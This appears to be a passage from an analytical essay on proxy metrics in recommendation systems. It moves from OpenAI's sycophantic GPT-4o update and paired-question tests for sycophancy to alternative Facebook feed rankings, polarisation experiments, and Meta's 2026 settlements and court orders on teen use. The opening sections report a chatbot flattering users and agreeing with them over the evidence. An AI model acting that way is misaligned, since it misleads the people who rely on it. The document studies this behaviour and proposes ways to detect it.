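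The first account blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised training and system prompts that explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy, and more ways for users to adjust its personality. The second account, published on 2 May, dealt with the launch process:

- Problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, can now block a launch, even if A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative.
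- Tests for sycophancy become part of the process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- OpenAI will announce small updates too, with their known limitations.

Allowing qualitative evidence to block a launch is the biggest change, because it would have reversed the decision in April. The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to judge. A user who enjoys constant praise may report being satisfied for months, so long-term satisfaction also needs a measure that doesn't depend on the user's approval.

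OpenAI was also less certain of its explanation than retellings often suggest. It called the explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports training a version without the thumbs data, which would directly test how much that signal mattered. Neither gives a figure for how sycophantic the model was before, during or after the update, so although the rollback removed the increase, the earlier version may have been sycophantic too.

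One simple way to measure sycophancy is to ask the model each question twice, with the user favouring one answer the first time and the opposite answer the second time. A model that agrees with the user both times is following the user rather than the evidence. Suppose the current model does this on 10 per cent of 1,000 questions and a candidate does it on 16 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The test needs no answer key, but it misses empty praise and would give a perfect score to a model that contradicts everyone. A team therefore also needs prompts that invite flattery and questions on which the user is right.

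### Which check would have caught each failure

For ChatGPT, the paired questions would probably have been enough. Comparing two models on 1,000 questions takes 4,000 replies, which require very little compute compared with training. The main drawbacks are the work of writing good questions and the launches that the test would delay by mistake.

Listening to the testers would also have worked, and the needless delays it would have caused can be estimated. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80 per cent of bad updates and 20 per cent of good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would stop 8 of the 10 bad ones and delay 18 of the 90 good ones, which is a little over two needless delays for each failure caught. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that rate it would face roughly one needless delay a year, which seems a modest drawback for a product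 with half a billion users.

Facebook's failure had two parts, and a single check would not have caught both. First, the formula promoted the wrong posts from the existing supply. Before launch, Facebook surveyed 69,000 people about what feedback they valued, but Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments. Asking a few thousand of those people to rate posts that would rise or fall under the new formula would have cost little. It might have delayed the launch by some weeks, which mattered because Facebook had given itself about a month.

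The second part was that publishers and parties changed what they posted. Neither that survey nor the three tests that Facebook ran on some of its users could have revealed this. Facebook would have had to launch the change in a few whole countries and wait several months while activity kept falling everywhere else. Such a comparison detects only large effects, but a shift from 50 to 80 per cent negative posts, if real and common, would have been large enough.

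Facebook had an easier chance to change course in the summer of 2018, when its surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. But it had no rule requiring a change after such a result, like the one OpenAI adopted after its own failure. Removing the weight on the angry reaction would apparently not have reduced activity, since activity didn't fall when Facebook set that weight to zero. Zuckerberg had refused in advance to accept a material loss of MSI, and the published documents don't show how much would have been lost by removing the downstream prediction for every post.

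## Changing what a feed is ranked by

When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, activity did not fall. An operator can make a change like this in a day, because the score is a weighted sum and each weight is a single number. Larger repairs add new terms to the sum:

score = engagement terms + *a* × predicted survey answer + *b* × quality + *c* × approval across groups

The operator can also let users adjust the feed, or drop the score and show posts in chronological order. It can combine most of these changes.

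| Change | Data it needs | Main cost | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight of easily triggered actions | Existing logs | Some engagement | Provoke an action that still counts |
| Predict survey answers | Thousands of answers a day | Interruptions for users | Raise the signals the predictor relies on |
| Score quality | Posts rated by people, and a classifier | Short-term use, wrongly demoted posts | Copy the style the classifier likes |
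| Rank by approval across groups (bridging) | Ratings from people who usually disagree | Less reach for posts only one side values | Pose as the other side |
| Give users controls | Users' settings | Design work for few users | Block or report rivals in large numbers |
| Order by time | Time of posting | Time spent and retention | Post constantly |

### Lowering weights

The hard part of lowering a weight is deciding how much to lower it. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate the weights that maximise long-term retention. A ranking formula often has hundreds of terms, so experiments can test only a few combinations. Estimates from ordinary user data are biased. An operator therefore does best to change one weight at a time.

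Lowering one weight also leaves publishers free to exploit the others. Suppose a publisher can provoke either 200 angry reactions at 5 points each or 20 long comments at 30 points each in a day. If the platform cuts the weight of angry reactions to zero, the publisher switches to comments and can still get 600 points a day, down from 1,000.

Some platforms lower weights only for sensitive subjects such as politics and health. This can reduce the reach of useful posts along with harmful ones. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* cites research showing that exposure to news increases knowledge and reduces misperceptions.

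### Predicting survey answers

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, although five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used such surveys. Meta has since published two tests.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that predicts whether a short video matches a viewer's interests. To train it, Meta asks a random sample of viewers each day to rate how well a video matches their interests from 1 to 5, then reduces the ratings to yes or no. The model's inputs are the main ranking model's existing predictions and some added features. Videos with a high predicted interest get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with a low one move down. Viewers confirmed 63 per cent of the matches the model predicted, compared with 48 per cent under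 Meta's earlier rules.

In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4 per cent, low ones fell 6.8 per cent and total engagement rose 5.2 per cent. The better ratings are weak evidence of a benefit, because the model was trained on the same survey question. Meta also reports higher retention but gives no figure.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different question at Meta, asking users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one shown. Adding the answers to a model of next-day return raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched their interests brought no significant improvement. So the question in Meta's Reels model did little to predict whether people returned the next day.

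The team trained a model to predict the likelihood of a positive answer, *p*, and adjusted each video's score as follows:

- above *p* = 0.76, add a fixed boost;
- between 0.38 and 0.76, change nothing;
- below 0.38, subtract an amount proportional to 0.38 − *p*.

The upper threshold is strict so that at least 80 per cent of boosted videos would get a positive answer. But a fixed boost rewards creators who raise a video's score from 0.75 to 0.77 as much as it rewards a large improvement. A boost that rises gradually with the score would avoid this.

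In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent (give or take 0.026), reports of bad content fell by 1.4 per cent, and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6 per cent. The 5.2 per cent gain in the Reels test was far larger, but that test measured something else and was published without confidence intervals. Bakhshi and colleagues note that two weeks can't establish long-term value to users. The question also has a weakness, because someone who regrets scrolling until two in the morning could truthfully answer "very likely".

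Random sampling makes survey answers harder to fake than likes, because a creator can't choose who gets the question. The model that predicts those answers is easier to game. If it relies on predicted likes and watch time, tricks that raise those will also raise the predicted answer. Fresh surveys can reveal the difference between predicted and actual answers, so the operator has to keep collecting answers after launch.

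### Scoring quality

A quality score is the same for everyone who views the post. Usually, paid raters apply written guidelines to a sample and a classifier extends their judgements to everything else. Some scores use a source's history instead. In 2019 Facebook found that many of the most popular American pages for groups such as Christians and African Americans were run from abroad, mainly from Kosovo and Macedonia. The pages mostly copied content that had already drawn high engagement. An originality score would count against such pages even though users responded to them.

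Cunningham and colleagues consider quality scores and surveys about individual items the most promising near-term changes. Most platforms already give quality substantial weight, and workshop participants generally believed that many such scores increase retention in the long run, though they often cause a short-term loss, as in YouTube's test of tabloid-style videos. Language models have made scoring cheaper. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) used classifiers to reorder comments, and readers found the reordered comments more respectful, trustworthy and interesting.

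But a classifier is also a proxy, and it may measure something simpler than its name suggests. Researchers planning one of the field trials described below had to drop a "nuance" classifier because it mostly detected long comments, so ranking by it would have rewarded padding. They also removed a profanity classifier that flagged constructive posts too often.

### Bridging

*Bridging* ranks posts by approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose 100 people from each of two political groups rate two posts.

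| | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post P | 90 | 20 | 110 | 20 |
| Post Q | 52 | 48 | 100 | 48 |

Post P has more total approval, but post Q has broader approval, so bridging ranks Q first. The rule needs enough ratings from both groups, and it can favour bland posts. If post P is an accurate report on a scandal in group 2's party, bridging will hide it from people who would benefit from reading it.

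Community Notes, the system on X that adds context to posts, uses bridging without asking anyone's politics. It infers viewpoints from past ratings:

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. A note needs a high helpfulness value, which it can get only if people with different viewpoints rate it well.

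Bridging makes fake votes less effective but doesn't stop them. In the example, if the feed ranked posts by total approval, a campaign would need only 11 fake votes to lift post Q above post P. Under bridging, it would need 54 accounts that count as members of group 2 to lift post P above post Q, since (20 + 54)/(100 + 54) is just over 48 per cent. Each account would also need a believable voting history.

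*Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that coordinated groups can fake agreement across viewpoints in the core algorithm of Community Notes, though X has further defences. Such groups can also block notes. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a group of about 20 per cent of raters suppressed every helpful note it targeted and left other notes unaffected. An operator can look for such suppression by tracking how many notes each side gets published. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), nobody has formally stated what bridging guarantees, so operators have to test how it behaves.

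### User controls and ordering by time

Controls let users hide topics, ask for less of something or change the ranking. Apart from following accounts, only a few per cent of users on most platforms use them. One platform raised participation up to tenfold with prompts and more visible buttons. Defaults matter more. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default.

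Even rare feedback can improve everyone's feed. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on the clicks users made to dismiss posts. Using the model in ranking raised "worth your time" survey scores by 3.3 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. But users also report and block accounts to reduce the reach of people they oppose, so some platforms cap the effect of these signals or give each user a trust score.

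Ordering a feed by time needs no prediction, but it reduces use more than any other option. When Facebook tried a largely chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down by 3 per cent after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Some users still prefer a chronological feed, and laws or settlements may require platforms to offer one.

### The Piccardi experiment on X

Outsiders can test a new ranking without the platform's help, with a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method.

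The researchers used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw. The researchers left the feed unchanged for three days, then altered it for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, they added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group.

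| Effect compared with control | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Share of posts liked | 4.96% → 4.15% | 4.48% → 5.46% |
| Share of posts reposted | 0.74% → 0.46% | 0.52% → 1.07% |

The effects on warmth are barely significant: the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of reducing hostile posts is 0.15 to 4.06. Warmth moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The changes in anger and sadness didn't show up in the survey after the experiment.

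Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and suggest that any effect would be small, but their figures don't support that much confidence. With fewer hostile posts in the feed, the share of posts liked was 16 per cent lower than in the control group and the share reposted was 38 per cent lower. Both shares were higher with more hostile posts. A platform would need a larger test before concluding that showing fewer hostile posts doesn't reduce engagement.

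### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer trial. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 American users to a control group or one of five new rankings, which worked on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. The team chose the first two rankings itself and took the other three from a competition among researchers:

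- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a conservative praising a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value. It scored each post from 1 to 5 for each party and used the lower score.
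- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with varied political leanings.

Taken together, the new rankings reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best available, even for engagement.

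However, an index of the good and bad experiences users reported on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Only two rankings individually had a significant effect on polarisation, *Add News* (0.044 standard deviations) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (0.042). The second did not significantly worsen user experience, so it has the best overall record of the five. *Diverse Approval*, the closest to the bridging rule in the example above, had no significant effect on polarisation and reduced time on X.

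The 1.5 points aren't directly comparable with the 2.1 in the earlier experiment, which measured only warmth towards the other party. In this trial, part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party. The researchers tested ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 3,739 answered the final survey, though dropout didn't differ between groups. Google Jigsaw, which built the classifiers for two of the rankings, helped fund the trial.

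The extension worked only on desktop computers, and creators had no reason to adapt to it. The researchers expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect because creators would post more constructively. But creators could equally learn to imitate whatever the classifier labels as constructive.

### Can better signals last?

Many practitioners believe that new signals can keep most of the benefit of engagement ranking. Meta's survey tests, the rise in time spent on X, and long experience with quality scores support this view. But most of the proven gains are small, and none of these recent tests lasted more than six months.

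Bridging signals and classifiers can both be gamed, but they are worth renewing because some signals are much harder to fake than others. A more serious objection is that ranking may not cause the problem. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a minimal platform on which language models could post, repost and follow each other. Echo chambers, a dominant elite and amplified extreme voices still emerged. Six remedies, including chronological and bridging feeds, brought modest improvements at best and made some outcomes worse. Simulated users may not behave like people, but the result suggests that a new ranking formula may not undo the effects of following and reposting.

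Others think the business model prevents change. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* says that companies often tie staff bonuses and promotions to engagement, and finds more innovation on services that don't depend on conventional advertising. Practitioners writing in Lawfare reject the idea that companies care only about engagement, arguing that a platform must keep its users' experience healthy if it wants to last. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) says platforms rank by engagement to retain users. If so, companies have a motive to adopt any change that improves retention, even if it reduces clicks somewhat. The business model still conflicts with changes that leave users better off but permanently reduce use. Such proposals can fail, as when Facebook refused to accept a material loss in its engagement metric.

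A different objection is that designers shouldn't choose values for users. Opposition to bipartisanship is one of the eight attitudes in the X experiment, yet people can have good reasons to oppose a deal between parties. Engagement weights also favour some values over others, so keeping them isn't neutral. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) instead uses a survey of each user's values to set the weights. But few people change their settings, so designers would still choose for most users through the default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to publish their weights and the metrics they use to judge product teams, which would at least let outsiders contest designers' choices.

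### A staged change

An operator should begin with the changes that are easiest to make and undo. Simulated users can help narrow a long list of candidate changes before any human test, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) proposes, but they shouldn't decide whether a change launches. The limits below are examples, and the operator should agree on the actual limits before each stage starts.

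| Stage | What to launch | What to measure | When to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six weeks, 500,000 users and an equal control group | Half the weight for one easily triggered action | 30-day return rate, survey answers | The data can't rule out a loss of 0.3 points in the return rate |
| 2. Three months, same size | A small weight on predicted survey answers | A second survey question that no model trains on | Only the trained question improves |
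| 3. Three months, same size | Quality or bridging scores for political and health posts | Human checks of demoted posts, by political group | More than 5% are wrongly demoted, or one side suffers far more errors |
| 4. Six months, a few whole countries | The version that passed | What creators post, and new human ratings | The score rises while the ratings fall |
| 5. Twelve months, everyone but a holdout | The same version | Retention and survey answers against the holdout | Either falls by more than its agreed limit |

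Stages 2 and 3 need a separate limit for time spent, such as a loss of 2 per cent for up to three months, because users take about that long to adjust to a new ranking. The test should still end immediately if the return rate falls by more than its limit or reports of serious harm rise.

The operator should keep the old formula running for the holdout, so engineers can restore it for everyone within hours. Restoring it won't undo the follows users have added or the habits creators have formed, which is why the change reaches whole countries only at stage 4.

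## Limits imposed by courts and legislators

An operator can undo its own ranking changes within hours, but a court order or statute can bind it for years. Judges and legislators can set rules for what a feed maximises, how the app looks and behaves, how long people use it, or what evidence the company must produce. Outsiders can most easily check time limits and settings, since anyone with a phone can see whether an app locks at midnight, but they need access to the company's code and data to check what its ranking maximises.

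### Meta's settlement with the states

In October 2023 a group of US states sued Meta. According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the states alleged that Meta's designs drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, that the company misled the public about the risks, and that it illegally collected data on children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later in a settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

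Public statements put the cost at anything from $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments listed in the court filing:

| Payment, in millions of dollars | Guaranteed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments | 11,657 | 16,681 |
| Separate complaints about user data shared with third parties | 459 | 459 |
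| States' legal and investigation costs | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 12,191 | 17,215 |

Without legal costs, the totals are $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, as New Jersey's attorney general announced. Meta's figure of about $18 billion probably includes a separate agreement with Texas, since the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives that sum for the two deals together.

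Florida refused to join. Its attorney general, quoted by Middle Tennessee State University, called the payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in the guaranteed part of a yearly instalment in less than two days.

The product changes apply to users under 18, who by default get two hours a day across Meta's covered apps. The apps also lock between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can loosen these limits. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, so a teenager who has used them up on short clips can still watch long videos. To stop creators from exploiting this exemption, the agreement excludes compilations and videos padded with silence or a still image from it.

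Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use and give an independent auditor data on how well these pauses work. By Kleinberg and colleagues' reasoning, the data could show how much of the teenagers' use is impulsive.

Some of the other terms are less strict than they sound. The filing hides the number of likes from teenagers by default, and a supervising parent can change that setting, although California's statement describes a ban. Meta does not have to turn autoplay off, but it must offer a switch to do so within three taps or swipes, and parents can require autoplay to stay off.

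By late December 2026, Meta must also let teenagers choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow. It must offer this choice soon after it identifies a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, unless the user turns the reminders off, and it may not favour either option. Regular prompts should reach more people than a buried setting. Still, far fewer people will probably choose the chronological feed than would keep it if it were the default, as Meta found with hidden like counts.

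### The part that depends on rivals

Meta owes the remaining $5.02 billion and must adopt stricter time limits only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all take on equivalent limits, comparable age checks and at least five years of audits. Their limits can come from an agreement, a law or a voluntary commitment certified by an auditor. Meta's default limit would then fall to 60 minutes per app, with two hours still the maximum across its apps, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. For the extra money to be due, rivals with annual profits above $10 billion must also face payments to the states at least as large as Meta's contingent payments.

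Meta justifies the condition in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) by saying that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". If a teenager replaces an hour of Instagram with an hour of TikTok, the limit has moved the exposure without reducing it. Meta has mixed incentives. Limits on its rivals would protect its share of teenagers' time, but it keeps the contingent money if the rivals never join.

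### Verdicts, statutes and European findings

New Mexico sued Meta separately. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) followed a jury trial in February and March and a second trial in May before a judge alone. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). On 6 August the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a *public nuisance*, meaning that they harm the public at large, and ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund to address the harm.

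The order also includes a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots, and mandatory warnings, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Ninety hours a month averages three hours a day, an hour more than the settlement's default. A monthly limit is also less effective than a daily one at preventing binges, since a teenager could use the apps for nine hours a day on ten days. The order sets no deadline for these changes, and Meta has said it will appeal.

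Also in March 2026, a California jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case about harm to a young user. More trials may follow, because the states' settlement leaves claims by individuals and school districts open. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal school-district case before trial. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, expected the next such case to go to trial in January 2027.

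California's SB 976, a 2024 law, restricts ranking more than the settlement does by barring platforms from giving minors a personalised feed without a parent's consent. A federal appeals court let most of the law stand in September 2025 but blocked its rule on hiding like counts. In August 2026 a court again refused to block the law, but that ruling doesn't decide whether every part of it is constitutional. Australia has moved towards making chronological feeds the default, which would affect far more people than the choice Meta is required to offer.

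The European Commission has issued only preliminary findings, which companies can contest before it makes a decision. In April 2026 it preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook had failed to keep out children under 13, and in July its findings on addictive design named infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. The April case could lead to a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to PPC Land.

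### What the measures change

| Measure | How it works | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or monthly time limit, night block | Caps exposure | What the feed selects in the permitted time |
| Hidden like counts | Changes the interface | A ranking formula that still rewards likes |
| Chronological feed as an option | Replaces the proxy for those who choose it | The ranked feed that everyone else keeps |
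| SB 976's rule on personalised feeds | Removes personal predictions from minors' feeds unless a parent consents | Adults' feeds, and minors whose parents consent |
| Reply to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports within six hours | Adds a floor | Wrong replies, and harm that nobody reports |
| Independent audit | Produces evidence | Anything the auditor has no duty to measure |

None of these measures makes a company rank its personalised feed by something closer to lasting value, and chronological order has its own faults. A court can remove a bad proxy or limit its use more easily than it can specify a good one, which the platforms themselves struggle to find.

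A two-hour daily limit weakens the incentive to hold on to the heaviest users, because a more compelling feed can no longer keep a teenager on Instagram for three hours a day. But a teenager who spends 40 minutes there can still triple that time before reaching the limit, and Meta can also show more adverts per minute. Creators have little reason to change what they post, since most of their audience still sees the ranked feed.

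Hiding like counts may reduce social comparison, and it also removes the kind of popularity signal that made hits less predictable in the Music Lab experiment. But a post with many early likes can still rise in the ranking.

### The case for treating design as a defect

Section 230, a US federal statute, shields companies from liability for hosting other people's content. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains that the state therefore sued over Meta's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products. Users write the posts in a feed, but the company chooses the score, the autoplay setting and the timing of notifications. EPIC, an American privacy group, says the states relied heavily on internal documents showing that Meta understood the risks its design choices posed to minors.

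The New Mexico judge compared the platforms to a polluter, writing that they "substantially contribute to the emissions that create risks of harm" (quoted in IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*). The comparison is useful for a proxy that leaves out some effects, since a factory that doesn't pay for dirty air has no reason to produce less of it. It fits less well in that, unlike smoke, the feed is something many users want and would lose something without.

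The free speech objection is that choosing and ordering posts is a form of editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court described such curation as constitutionally protected expression, but it did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected. A company that ranks purely by predicted clicks may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that also enforces its own standards of quality. Users' rights are also at stake, because Meta must check the age of every covered user in the states that settled, and adults who don't submit to a check risk being treated as teenagers.

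Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports a concern that the states won concessions that would not have survived constitutional scrutiny as a law or court order. The default on like counts supports this, since the appeals court blocked a similar rule in SB 976. Because Meta consented, no court had to decide whether the states could have imposed the terms. TikTok or YouTube could refuse the terms and challenge any law requiring them, so the free-speech dispute may also determine whether the stricter limits take effect and the last $5 billion is paid.

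Harm is also disputed. The New Mexico court found that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. Critics can reply that the crisis has many other causes, but the judge answered that a defendant must take its victims as it finds them, so teenagers' existing vulnerability doesn't excuse the company. That reasoning may be enough to assign responsibility, but it doesn't show how much better off teenagers would be with a different feed. The chronological-feed experiments of 2020 don't show this either, because they focused on adults' politics. The settlement ended the states' trial before a verdict, so it adds no finding on the question.

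### How a company could game its compliance figures

A legal target is also a proxy, and a company bound by it has a reason to spend as little as possible on meeting it. The settlement limits how often Meta may mistake a teenager for an adult. For age checks licensed from other companies, the limit after one year is 3 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 and 10 per cent of those aged 16 and 17. For Meta's own methods, the limits for the same age groups start at 7 and 14 per cent and fall to 5 and 10 per cent after two years.

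The result depends on the mix of ages in the test sample. Suppose a method mistakes 6 per cent of 16-year-olds and 16 per cent of 17-year-olds for adults. With equal numbers of both, the error rate is 11 per cent and the method fails. If 70 per cent of the sample are 16 and the rest are 17, the rate is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 16 = 9 per cent and the same method passes. The agreement requires accredited outside testers and results for different demographic groups, including age, which makes it harder to pass a method by changing the mix. Separate limits for each year of age would prevent this.

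Repeated attempts can make a method that passes its test much weaker in use. Meta must limit each user to three completed attempts per method in a day, four in a month and six in two years. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of classing a teenager as an adult, and one such result is enough, the chance of getting through is:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 per cent over two years

The true figure should be lower, because a method that classifies a face as young once will usually do so again. But teenagers who want to pass as adults will try harder than volunteers in a test. An auditor could check this by measuring how many known teenagers have adult status after a year, however many attempts they made.

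The error rate also doesn't count adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers, so a method that labelled everyone a teenager would score zero. Meta is unlikely to go that far, since it would lose adult users' time, but a regulator that tightens the limit without tracking misclassified adults could lock many adults out.

Teenagers could also avoid the time limit by opening a new account every fortnight, because a user who claims to be an adult and hasn't had an age check gets only a few of the protections for teenagers in the first 14 days. Meta must therefore use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to link accounts that probably belong to the same teenager, and report each year on how well this works.

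Other targets have similar gaps. Meta could meet a target of answering 90 per cent of teenagers' reports within six hours by replying automatically to the 900 easiest of every 1,000 reports and leaving the 100 most serious for weeks. It could also meet the target by rejecting every report immediately. The auditor can detect both tactics by having people judge a random sample of the replies and by tracking how long the slowest tenth of replies take.

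Meta sets its own target for how many accounts belonging to children under 13 it will remove in the second year, and the auditor tells the states whether the target is reasonable. Removing 200,000 accounts would be a good result if 250,000 children had accounts and a poor one if 3 million did. Removals also rise if more children sign up or if Meta deletes older users' accounts by mistake. A better measure would be the percentage of active accounts in a random sample that belong to children, which falls only when fewer of them are on the service.
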